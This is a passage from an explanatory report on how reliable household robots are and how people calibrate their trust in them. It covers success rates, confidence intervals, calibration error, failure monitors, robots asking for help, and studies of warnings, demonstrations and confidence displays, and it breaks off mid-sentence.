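Robots do much better on short tasks than on long ones. In *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026), a model called R²-WAM attempted 24 simulated tabletop tasks 50 times each. It moved a tray onto a plate in 98% of attempts, but put a cup in a drawer and closed the drawer in only 54%.

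*LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) allows a fairer comparison of single-step and multi-step tasks, because one model did both and outsiders checked the results. The maintainers of RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, ran the model 30 times on each of 50 tasks. Its success rates on the 18 single-step tasks ranged from 13% for turning off a stove to 97% for moving an object from the sink to the counter. It rarely succeeded on the 32 multi-step tasks, and it never fetched toasted bread.

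| Test | Setting | Who ran it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5, three long chores | 30 unfamiliar real homes | The developer | 56% |
| Gemma, household tasks | One simulated house | Outside researchers | 60% |
| Gemma, the same tasks | Ten other simulated homes | Outside researchers | 42% |
| R²-WAM, short tabletop tasks | Simulation | The developer | 85% |
| LY-GWM, single-step kitchen tasks | Simulation | The benchmark's maintainers | 48% |
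| LY-GWM, multi-step kitchen tasks | Simulation | The benchmark's maintainers | 10% |

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a robot puts away each toy with a 96% chance of success, and one failure doesn't affect the next, its chance of putting away all 14 toys is

0.96¹⁴ ≈ 56%

An owner who watches it handle three or four toys will probably see no mistakes and expect it to finish the room.

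Partial credit can hide how often a robot fails to finish a task. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2026 competition on 100 simulated household activities, scores each attempt by the fraction of the task's conditions that the robot meets, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). A robot that always meets four conditions out of five would score 80% with a success rate of zero. The owner would need to know that success rate if, for example, the unmet condition were that the oven is off.

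Success rates also go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks, across five sets of robot tasks, that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, but the February ratings by Rivière and Denain are probably too low now. An owner who relies on last year's figures may trust a robot too little if it has since had a software update.

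### Attempts behind a success rate

Many published success rates rest on very few attempts. Sheidlower and colleagues showed participants real evaluations, including one with 4 successes in 5 attempts and another with 1 in 5. A robot that usually succeeds much less than 80% of the time could still succeed in 4 of 5 attempts by luck.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, which contains the true rate in at least 95% of such tests. The lower end is the success rate p at which a robot would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time:

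5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

Solving for p gives a lower limit of about 28%, and similar reasoning gives an upper limit of 99.5%. A robot that succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts might therefore drop anywhere from almost none to nearly three-quarters of the vases it handles.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
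| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76% to 83% |

The same method gives an interval of 52% to 61% for Figure's 237 of 420. That is too narrow if some homes are much harder than others, because 14 trials in one bedroom provide less information than 14 trials in 14 bedrooms. The interval is also for the average home, and the rate in any one owner's home may be well outside it.

Some tests give each model only one attempt per task. In *RobotWorld* (2026), several AI models each tried 84 robot tasks once, and together they solved 21. A model that succeeds at a task half the time has an even chance of failing its only attempt and appearing unable to do the task. Results across all 84 tasks give a rough idea of a model's overall ability, but one attempt is nearly useless to an owner who wants to know about a particular task.

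Small samples matter less when the difference is large. *CAPEX* (2026) tested a method that helps a general-purpose model learn from its experience of controlling a robot in a simulated kitchen. With this method, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set up a coffee mug 6 times out of 20, up from 3, which could easily be chance. It also moved an object from a drawer to the counter 13 times, up from 0, a difference too large to be chance. A model's success rate can evidently depend heavily on the software around it, so knowing which model a robot uses is not enough to tell how well the robot works.

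Promotional videos provide even less information. Figure released footage of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts. A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 90% chance of producing at least one successful take in 22 attempts.

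### Expected calibration error

A robot that could predict its own failures would be useful even with a modest success rate, because its owner could put away a vase that the robot predicted it would drop. This requires good confidence calibration, which researchers usually measure by expected calibration error. They record the robot's estimated chance of success before each attempt, group attempts with similar estimates, and compare the average estimate in each group with how often the robot succeeded. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of attempts in each group.

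Suppose a robot states its confidence before 100 attempts to put something on a shelf.

| Stated confidence | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 40% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is

0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 12 points

The robot is overconfident when it is nearly sure and underconfident when it is doubtful. Comparing its average confidence (78%) with its success rate (72%) would hide this pattern and show a gap of only 6 points.

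If the robot had reported 72%, its overall success rate, before every attempt, its expected calibration error would be zero, but the owner would learn nothing about which objects it was likely to drop. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better, and a robot can lower it by reporting high confidence before attempts that succeed and low confidence before those that fail.

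### Reading confidence from a robot foundation model

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studied whether robot foundation models already contain usable estimates of how likely they are to succeed. Some of these models choose each small movement much as a language model chooses a word. OpenVLA, for example, sets seven values, six for the motion of the hand and one for opening or closing the gripper. It assigns a probability to every possible setting of each value and picks the most likely one. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the seven chosen settings to get the robot's confidence. If they were 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 1.00, the robot's confidence would be 83%.

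These probabilities measure the model's confidence in its next movement, so they may not match its chance of finishing the task. Zollo and Zemel tested whether they match, using four models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. They ran 500 attempts for each of 22 combinations of model and task group, and recorded the model's confidence before the robot moved.

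The table compares some of their results with the Brier score a robot would get by always reporting its average success rate for the task group.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score for always quoting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, different objects | 93.6% | 4.6 points | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, different objects | 88.0% | 6.0 points | 0.108 | 0.106 |
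| OpenVLA, different positions | 82.8% | 8.8 points | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, different goals | 75.8% | 15.1 points | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, longer tasks | 53.2% | 38.1 points | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| UniVLA, different positions | 97.2% | 16.2 points | 0.064 | 0.027 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on tasks they were good at, so their confidence was least reliable on the tasks they did poorly, where an owner would need it most. UniVLA and NORA, the fourth model, did not clearly show this pattern. UniVLA succeeded 97% of the time with different positions but still had a calibration error of 16 points, nearly all of which must be underconfidence. An owner who believed its confidence would supervise it more than necessary.

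The last column shows that in all 22 combinations, always predicting the average success rate would have given a better Brier score than the model's own confidence before it moved. The average has the advantage of hindsight, since it comes from the same 500 attempts. But a manufacturer that has tested a task that thoroughly would do better to print the success rate on the box than to display this kind of confidence. It couldn't do this for a new task, because it wouldn't have an average yet.

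A robot's confidence becomes more informative once it has started the task. In the six combinations that Zollo and Zemel followed over time with OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. The difference in confidence between successful and failed attempts was also largest around the middle. Towards the end, the model may assign high confidence to its next movement even though, for example, a bottle has already fallen over.

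Zollo and Zemel tried two ways of improving the estimates. One, a prompt ensemble, averages the robot's confidence across several wordings of a request, because confidence depends on how the owner words it. Another language model wrote 20 versions of each instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", but the robot still acted on the original. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error from 8.8 to 5.3 points with different positions and from 15.1 to 11.6 with different goals. It barely helped UniVLA (16.2 to 15.7) and did not help MolmoAct (11.3 to 11.4).

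The other method, action-wise Platt scaling, corrects the confidence using past results. Ordinary Platt scaling fits a single curve that converts stated confidence into a more accurate figure:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

Here c is the original confidence, and α and β are fitted to a set of attempts with known outcomes. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error could differ by a factor of two between movements, such as moving the hand sideways and turning the wrist. So they fitted a separate curve to each of the seven values and averaged the results, which cut the error by up to almost 20% compared with a single curve. The correction needs about 100 recorded attempts at the same group of tasks, which an owner making a new request doesn't have.

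All of these results come from simulated tasks similar to those in the models' training. Zollo and Zemel did not test unfamiliar tasks, on which other kinds of AI model often become less well calibrated. Their method also doesn't apply directly to robot foundation models that produce smooth movements without choosing from a list of possible movements.

### Detecting failure during a task

A run-time monitor watches the robot during an attempt and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so it doesn't have to predict the outcome before the robot starts. Zollo and Zemel describe SAFE, a 2025 detector that reads the internal activity of a robot foundation model and is meant to work across many tasks. Another 2025 method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful attempts and looks for departures from them. That suits a home, where collecting examples of failure can mean breaking household objects,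 but designers can't tell from successes alone how many failures the monitor will miss.

A monitor's detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of successes that do. A more sensitive setting raises both. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

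*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examined a monitor based on a world model, which predicts what will happen after each of the robot's movements. A common fault in such models is that they keep predicting success when the robot is failing. On 225 simulated attempts to open or close drawers and doors, about half of them failures, the original model had an AUROC of 0.634. More varied training raised it to 0.839. If the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of the same width, a monitor that raises false alarms on 10% of successes would catch about 21% of failures with the original model and about 55% after the more varied training.

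The researchers took these scores three-quarters of the way through each attempt. In a one-minute task, that leaves 15 seconds to step in, which is enough if the robot is about to close a door on something but too late if it dropped a vase after 30 seconds. AUROC does not measure warning time, the interval between the alarm and the damage, which is as important as the detection rate.

Training that improves a robot's predictions can also make the robot less skilled. When the researchers trained the world model mainly on grasping, its predictions changed more when movements were altered, but the robot's success at opening a drawer fell from 28 in 30 to 17 in 30.

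A monitor's alarms are less likely to be correct when the robot fails less often. The monitor that catches 55% of failures also raises false alarms on 10% of successes. If a robot failed 44 times in 100, as Figure's did, the monitor would raise about 24 correct alarms and 6 false ones. If the robot failed 10 times in 100, the monitor would raise 5 or 6 correct alarms and 9 false ones. Improving the robot without improving the monitor would make most alarms false, and a household might start to ignore them.

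A robot can reduce false alarms by acting on low confidence only when it matters. Zollo and Zemel illustrate this with a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule stops the robot if its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its hand is within a few inches of an object. In one attempt, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked over the bottle. In another, it would have interrupted a successful grasp. These are only examples, so they don't show how often the rule would detect failures.

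### Robots that ask for help

Some robots ask a question when they are unsure. Much of the research on this began with KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. It decides when a request is ambiguous enough that a robot that plans with a language model should ask its owner for help. The language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability, and KnowNo then uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which actions to keep. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the owner to choose.

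The method needs a set of example requests for which people have marked the right action. For each example, the designer calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the language model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely. To be right at least 90% of the time with 99 examples, the designer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, with n examples and an acceptable error rate of ε, the position of the cutoff is

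(n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

If the 90th score is 0.85, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose its owner asks it to put a vase on the shelf, and it assigns probabilities of 0.55 to the upper shelf, 0.30 to the lower shelf, 0.10 to the bookcase and 0.05 to the cupboard. It keeps the first two options and asks which shelf the owner means.

The guarantee holds because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the robot keeps the right action. This is true however poor the language model is, although with a poor model the robot will keep more actions and ask more questions.

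The guarantee is narrower than an owner might think, because it covers the choice between the shelves but does not cover whether the gripper will hold the vase. It also assumes that the right action is on the list and that the owner answers correctly. The 90% is an average over all requests, so robots could choose wrongly on 5% of requests in 90 homes and 55% in 10 others and still have an overall error rate of 10%.

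The guarantee assumes that new requests come from the same source as the examples, and a new home can break that assumption. If all 99 examples come from three test apartments, a request in a farmhouse with two pantries and a workshop may well score higher than they did. The robot would then discard the right action more than 10% of the time, with no sign that anything had changed. Gemma's drop from a predicted 60% to 42% in *HomeLoop* shows that results from one house can carry over poorly to others. Designers can collect examples in many homes or update the cutoff as an owner corrects the robot, but updating takes time and depends on the owner noticing the errors.

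The same limits apply when designers use conformal prediction to set a run-time monitor's threshold. They can hold false alarms to 10% of successful attempts under test conditions, but a dim kitchen may differ so much from those conditions that the monitor raises an alarm on every attempt. Zollo and Zemel mention a 2026 system by Yuan and colleagues that separates uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the movement. It can ask a question in the first case and request physical help in the second, which makes sense because an answer from the owner won't improve a weak grip.

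### A task the robot has never tried

Sheidlower and colleagues showed people success rates from real evaluations as if they were a robot's own estimates for new tasks, so they did not have to build a system that could make such estimates. In one example, the success rate for moving a bottle of green tea to the refrigerator door was 1 in 5, while the rate for the task that members of their lab had judged most similar was 4 in 5.

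An owner who knew only the robot's results on the similar task would have expected it to succeed 80% of the time. The true success rates may be closer than the measured ones, since two tasks with the same 50% success rate would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. But either the similar task was a poor guide or five attempts were too few to tell, and in both cases the owner could not rely on the 80% figure.

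A manufacturer can honestly report how the robot performed on the most similar task that has been tested, including the number of attempts and homes, the software version, and how the robot failed. For example, it could tell an owner that the robot has never shelved a vase, but that with its current software it shelved bottles in 16 of 20 attempts across four test homes and dropped the other four. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate with bottles would be 56% to 94%, and a vase may be harder to grip. How people interpret such figures is a separate question.

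Giving a percentage for the vase itself would be honest only if the manufacturer had tested the robot's predictions on tasks new to the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking confidence against observed accuracy, including under conditions outside the training data. A manufacturer could hold back 50 tasks from training, record the robot's stated chance of success on each, and then have the robot attempt each one many times. Zollo and Zemel leave this kind of test to future work.

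A manufacturer may be able to say more about what the robot won't do. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should meet its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations even when it can't finish the task. For example, it might fail to shelve a vase, but it should never swing the vase near a child's head. They warn that these protections can fail, for instance because the robot misreads its surroundings or because stopping is itself unsafe, as when the robot is tilting a pan of hot oil over the sink. Safety promises therefore need testing in unfamiliar homes as much as success rates do.

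Owners can also test the robot themselves by having it shelve a plastic vase first. Three successes in three attempts would rule out only success rates below about 29%, but one drop would be a good reason to shelve the real vase by hand.

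## Trials of what people are told before the robot starts

People form expectations of a household robot before it moves, based on a success rate, a warning, a video or its face. Researchers have tried to make those expectations more accurate but have mostly judged the results by what people said.

### Success rates and failure cases

Sheidlower and colleagues ran the most direct test for household robots. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed basic checks. The other 101 each considered 16 tasks. For each task, they read the request, saw a picture of the robot, and received some, all or none of four kinds of information.

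| Information | Example | Found it useful | Raised comfort | Improved prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 1 in 5 for moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door | 79% | Yes, if the rate was high | Yes |
| Estimated failure case | The robot may try to pick up the wrong object | 63% | No | No |
| Success rate on a related task | 4 in 5 for moving a can of soup | 84% | Yes, if the rate was high | No |
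| Failure case on a related task | The robot gripped the can and then stopped | 71% | No | No |

Participants rated statements about the robot from 1 to 5, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers picked the video at random using the robot's real success rate, so if it succeeded at a task 80% of the time, participants had an 80% chance of seeing a success.

Each kind of information made people feel better able to assess the robot, and success rates did so more than failure cases. People's comfort depended more on the robot's success rate, which explained 26% of the variation, than on the amount of information they had read, which explained about 1%. This difference is a good sign for trust calibration.

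The evidence on prediction is weaker. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred participants' predictions from their confidence ratings instead of asking for a forecast. Participants who agreed that they were confident of success were counted as predicting success, and all others, including those who answered "neutral", were counted as predicting failure. Only giving participants the estimated success rate significantly improved these inferred predictions, to 61.9% correct.

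The 61.9% accuracy is lower than people would have achieved by ignoring the estimates and always predicting success, which would have been right about 66% of the time. Predicting success only when the estimated rate was above half would have been right about 76% of the time. The scoring may explain much of the shortfall. A cautious person who answered "neutral" about a task with an 80% success rate was counted as predicting failure, and so was wrong four times in five. The 61.9% probably understates what people understood, but it is not evidence that they used the rates well. They also had better information than a real robot could give them, because the "estimates" were the measured rates.

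Success rates on the related tasks were a poor guide to those on the requested tasks. They differed by 30 percentage points on average, although small samples may explain some of the gaps. For example, the robot closed an oven door in 4 of 5 attempts but pushed down a toaster lever in only 1 of 5, even though the lab had judged the two tasks to be each other's closest match. Someone who predicted success whenever the related task's rate was above half would have been right only 49% of the time. Even so, 84% of participants called this information useful, a higher share than for any other kind of information. A manufacturer that reports results on a similar task therefore needs evidence that those results predict success on the task the user wants done.

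Sheidlower and colleagues also suspect overconfidence, because the estimated success rate averaged only about 76% when participants gave their highest confidence rating. But only eight tasks had rates of 80% or more, and those eight averaged 82.5%, so even a participant who gave the top rating only to the best tasks could not have averaged much above 76%.

Descriptions of failures did not make participants more comfortable, although most found them useful. This makes sense, because knowing how a robot might drop a can helps its owner prepare for the accident but doesn't make it less likely. The result may also be desirable, because descriptions that made people more comfortable however serious the failure would work as advertising.

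Failure cases can still help an owner decide how closely to watch. The robots moved a can of soup and a pot with the same 80% success rate, but a robot that failed with the soup stopped with the can in its gripper, while one that failed with the pot pushed it towards the edge of the stove. An owner might leave the room while the robot moves the soup but stay while it moves the pot. Sheidlower and colleagues compared comfort with and without failure cases, so they could have missed an effect if the soup description reassured people and the pot description worried them, leaving average comfort unchanged. They also did not ask whether people would stay in the room.

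The researchers then asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a real robot arm repeatedly try to put cans of soup on a shelf. Most rated all four kinds of information useful, with no significant differences. Their worries were more concrete than the online participants' worries. For example, one person imagined a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. The lobby participants did not predict outcomes or decide whether to use the robot, so this part of the study concerns only what people want to know.

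### Lower expectations

A simpler approach is to warn people that a task is hard. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010), 317 people watched a 30-second video of a delivery robot and read a short story about it. In some versions of the story, Chris asks the robot for a Coke and it brings a Sprite. In half of those versions, the robot had warned that it might find it hard to tell Coke from other sodas.

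The warning made people trust the robot more after the mistake (3.01 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.73 without the warning) and rate it as more competent (3.27, compared with 3.03). The mistake cut trust by 0.95 points when the robot gave no warning and did nothing to make up for it. The warning made almost no difference to whether people thought Chris would use the service again (2.94 without it and 2.97 with it).

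Lee and colleagues did not measure trust calibration, since readers saw a single error and had no success rate to compare with their trust. The robot also seemed more competent with the warning than without it, although it made the same mistake. That could be reasonable, because a robot that can identify the tasks it is likely to fail is more useful than one that can't. But a company could also make its robot seem more competent by attaching a warning to every task. Nobody in the study read a scenario in which the robot brought the right drink after a warning, so the results do not show whether warnings discourage people from using robots that would have succeeded.

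Lowering people's expectations of a robot may also make them happier with it. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, gave 24 people high or low expectations of a robotic pet, either Pleo, a toy dinosaur, or AIBO, a robot dog. People with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent, which went against the theory that people see what they expect to see. But each combination of robot and expectation had only about six people, and neither disappointment nor competence ratings measure trust calibration.

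An owner can be satisfied with a robot and still misjudge how reliable it is. If a robot shelves vases safely 90 times in 100 and the manufacturer promises 60, the owner may be pleasantly surprised, but only after using it. Dennler, Ruan and colleagues warn in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that if designers set expectations too low, people will expect the robot to be useless. An owner who expects that may never let the robot shelve a vase, and so never learn that it is more reliable than they thought.

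### Moments when the robot's choice matters

A general warning does not tell people when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead showed people how a robot acts in critical states, the situations where its choice of action matters most. They identified these from the robot's own learned estimates of how well each action would turn out. A state s is critical if

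max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Here Q(s, a) is the result the robot expects if it takes action a in state s, and t is a threshold that the designer chooses. Suppose a robot carrying a vase across a room has four possible movements, with expected results of 10, 9, 9 and 8. The best is 1 point above the average. At the edge of the shelf, one movement is worth 10 and the other three are worth 0, so the best is 7.5 points above the average. With a threshold of 5, only the state at the shelf is critical. If the robot's list of critical states left out that state, the owner would have good reason to take the vase there.

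Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to flaws in such a list. They showed 72 people examples from the video game Pong, or told them only that the player won 95% of the time. People who saw the player make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it significantly less. But trust did not fall significantly when the list omitted a critical state, even though the omission meant the player had not learned something important. People may find it hard to notice what is missing. Nearly half of those who saw a correct list still said they would take control in a critical state.

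In the main experiment, 60 people judged two simulated self-driving cars. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once in 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed about once in 640 time steps, and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better car could handle. Some participants saw each car in ten critical states, some watched it drive for a minute, and some saw it in randomly chosen situations. To test trust calibration, the experiment measured whether people said they would take control more often from the worse car.

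Only the people who had seen critical states did so significantly (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings leaned only weakly in the same direction. This is useful because the cars' overall crash rates differed by only about 9%, too little for people to learn much from a summary figure.

However, participants only said how likely they were to take control, and never had to do it in a moving car. Those who had seen critical states also said they were less likely to take control of either car in dangerous situations. Huang and colleagues set no standard for how often a good supervisor would step in, so these participants may have relied on both cars too much.

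The method would be harder to use for a new household request. The researchers ran each car for 10,000 time steps to find its critical states. A home robot would need similar data, perhaps from simulating the task, before it could show its owner the critical states.

### Demonstrations that teach people what a robot can do

In *Show Me What You Can Do*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested whether a few demonstrations could teach people how far a robot arm can reach. They assumed that people who see the hand pass near a point will think the arm can reach it. Their software used this assumption to keep a running estimate of what a viewer believed, and it steered the next demonstration through places the viewer probably still thought were out of reach.

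Gao and colleagues had participants watch several demonstrations by a simulated arm, estimate where it could reach, and then take turns with it to clear objects from a shared workspace as fast as possible. The researchers measured trust calibration by comparing the estimates with the arm's real reach. People's estimates were significantly more accurate after the chosen demonstrations than after ordinary movements. They also worked more efficiently with the robot and rated it as more predictable and reliable. This is the clearest evidence that information given in advance can change what people do.

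Reach is unusually easy to demonstrate because an arm that can touch the top shelf once can normally do so again. The same arm may shelve a vase safely once and drop it the next time, so demonstrations are better for showing fixed limits, such as reach or the largest object that fits in the gripper, than for showing success rates.

Other researchers choose demonstrations that teach people how a robot makes decisions. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people watched five or seven demonstrations in each of three simple simulated worlds, then predicted what the robot would do in new ones. The software chose demonstrations based on what else the viewer might expect the robot to do.

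Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, had people correct faulty demonstrations of a robot's behavior. In one scenario, a robot taxi had to deliver a package while avoiding mud and passing through charging stations when that was worthwhile. The results suggest that correcting mistakes and explaining one's reasoning help people remember the robot's rules. Both projects measured how well people predicted the robot's movements, which is only part of trust calibration. An owner could predict a robot's route to the shelf without knowing how often it drops things.

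### Faces, soft surfaces and promotional videos

A robot's appearance also gives people information about it, accurate or not. *Warning*, a paper on the expectations robot design creates, gives the example of people assuming that a humanoid robot can hold a conversation. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may make such mistakes because they see a robot do one thing well and assume it can do others, or because they think that what is easy for them, such as telling two cans apart, is easy for a robot.

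Pagliarani and colleagues argue that makers of home robots encourage these mistakes with expressive faces, plush surfaces and carefully selected videos. They cite research in which cuteness made robot faces seem more trustworthy, and a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots, though a soft gripper can still drop things.

A robot's manner can affect how people behave as well as how they rate the robot. In *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human Robot Cooperation* (Goetz, Kiesler and Powers, 2003), a serious or a playful robot asked people to exercise. They exercised for 53 seconds on average with the serious robot and 25 seconds with the playful one. The study measured compliance but not whether the robot deserved it. A manufacturer could use the same effect to encourage physiotherapy or to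 make bad advice more persuasive.

Friendly looks do not necessarily protect a robot's reputation after a mistake. In Lee and colleagues' study, people initially preferred Snackbot, a robot with a head and a mouth, to HERB, a more machine-like robot with one arm. But bringing the wrong drink lowered both robots' ratings by about the same amount.

Short videos strongly affect how capable a robot seems. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) showed 200 people two- to three-minute videos of a robot working in a restaurant. The robot worked flawlessly in one version, while in the other it misunderstood people, broke social rules and shut down partway through. People rated how well the robot could perceive and interpret its surroundings on a seven-point scale. The typical rating for Furhat, a talking head, was 4.0 after the flawless video and 2.85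 after the other. For Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, the ratings were 3.71 and 2.71.

Viewers reasonably thought less of a robot they had just seen fail. But a company chooses which video to release, and even an unreliable robot can sometimes perform flawlessly on camera. It would help if the company also published the number of attempts and said whether a person was operating the robot. Yadollahi and colleagues collected viewers' ratings straight after the videos, so the impression may fade, but a buyer could place an order before it does.

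### Structured first sessions

Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", structured first sessions in which owners experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. They compare this with partly automated cars, whose drivers often learn the system's limits by watching it fail during their first few drives. They cite no trial of such sessions. Gao and colleagues' demonstrations are the closest tested equivalent, but they covered only the reach of a simulated arm.

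A practice session is a sensible idea, but an ordinary one would usually miss rare failures, as a one-hour experiment would, and could leave the owner more confident than before. The manufacturer would have to choose tasks near the limit of the robot's abilities, such as lifting a plastic copy of the kind of tall, smooth vase it often drops. This could teach the owner which objects to keep away from the robot, but not how often it fails in daily use, because the session would contain far more failures than usual.

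Seeing several failures on the first day could also make an owner give up on a good robot. Telling the owner beforehand that the vase is a hard case might help, and Lee and colleagues' results modestly support this. The session should also include tasks the robot does reliably, so the owner learns to tell them from the hard ones. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's software may improve while its owner still believes what they learned in the first session, so the owner may need another session after a major update.

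A trial should record what owners do as well as how they feel. *Do People Trust Robots that Learn in the Home?* (Moorman and Gombolay, 2022) describes a plan for a related experiment, without results. Participants would watch a robot learn a task, such as pouring cold water, then see ten clips of it attempting a riskier version, such as pouring hot water from a kettle. They could press a stop button if they expected a failure. Seven of the ten clips would show failures, so someone who pressed the button during every clip would be right 70% of the time. Researchers would need to count unnecessary stops as well as missed failures. Researchers could test structured first sessions by giving half of a group of new owners a session and the other half an ordinary manual, then comparing both counts after a week and after three months.

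### Strength of the evidence

The table ranks the measures by the evidence that they improve trust calibration, strongest first.

| Measure | Test of trust calibration | Change in behaviour | Change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen demonstrations of reach | Estimated reach against real reach | More efficient work with a simulated robot | More accurate estimates |
| Critical states | More takeovers from the worse car | Not measured | More stated takeovers from the worse car, but only a weak trend in trust |
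| Estimated success rate | Inferred prediction against outcome | Not measured | Comfort followed the rate, and 61.9% of predictions were right |
| Correcting wrong demonstrations | Predicted movements against real ones | Not measured | Signs of better memory for the robot's rules |
| Failure cases | Inferred prediction against outcome | Not measured | People felt better informed but predicted no better |
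| Warning about a hard task | None | Not measured | Higher trust after a mistake |
| Low promises | None | Not reported | Less disappointment and higher competence ratings |
| Structured first session | None yet | No trial cited | No trial cited |

Critical states rank above success rates, despite a smaller sample. They were compared directly with other ways of introducing a system, and people's answers distinguished a better system from a worse one. Success rates would be much easier to put on a home robot today, and they rank low partly because of how Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions.

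With a small change, their experiment could measure behaviour. Participants could choose whether to give each task to the robot, earning 10 cents if it succeeded and losing 30 cents if it failed. Handing over a task would make money on average only if the robot's success rate on it was above 75%. Eight of the 16 tasks met that standard, so researchers could count how often people handed over those eight and how often they kept the others.

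## Trials of signals, explanations and apologies while the robot works

Information an owner gets before a robot starts work can go out of date within minutes, for example if the light fades or a gripper pad gets wet. The robot can keep its owner informed as it works by displaying its confidence, warning against a particular choice, or explaining or apologising for a mistake. Many trials of these measures show only that reliance on the robot rose or fell. To demonstrate better calibration, a trial has to show that people relied on the robot less when it was likely to fail, but not when it was likely to succeed.

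### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the robot's estimate of how well it is doing, so it helps only as far as that estimate is accurate. In Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues' 2013 slalom experiment, 16 drivers had such a display, in one of two designs, and 12 did not. According to Yanco, one of the researchers, the display made no difference to trust, but drivers who had it made better choices about when to steer and when to let the robot steer. They also changed mode more often and had a heavier workload. Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing.

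The drivers' choices improved while their trust stayed the same, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the benefit. (According to a summary of the wider project on Grantome, a database of research grants, status feedback can improve trust, so the team's experiments may not all have agreed.) But the display may not have caused the better choices. The drivers who had it averaged 22 years old, while those without it averaged 37, and younger people may be quicker at switching between modes on a screen.

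Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, found that constantly displaying a drone's reliability did little to calibrate trust. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints, where they could either let the drone inspect the road automatically or examine a photograph themselves. An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. In fine weather it was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm darkened the picture and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. People who examined the photographs themselves were right about 80% of the time in fine weather and 85% to 90% of the time in the storm.

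The sensible policy was to use the drone in fine weather and check by eye in the storm. But the 28 people who had only the indicator and the weather to guide them made 15% of the inspections themselves in fine weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Time pressure does not fully excuse the participants. They had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers expected each checkpoint to take 10 seconds of flight, plus 10 seconds for an automatic inspection or 15 for a manual one. Inspecting every checkpoint automatically would take 440 seconds, leaving time to switch 14 inspections to manual at 5 extra seconds each, enough for nearly every checkpoint in the storm. But participants may not have worked this out. Every participant had the indicator, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done even worse without it.

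### Warnings after a doubtful choice

Okamura and Yamada's main interest was in a system that speaks up only when a person's reliance looks wrong. It cannot observe trust, so it infers trust from choices. Let a be the robot's real chance of success and t the person's estimate of it. Let m be the person's real chance of success by hand and s their estimate of that. The definitions are

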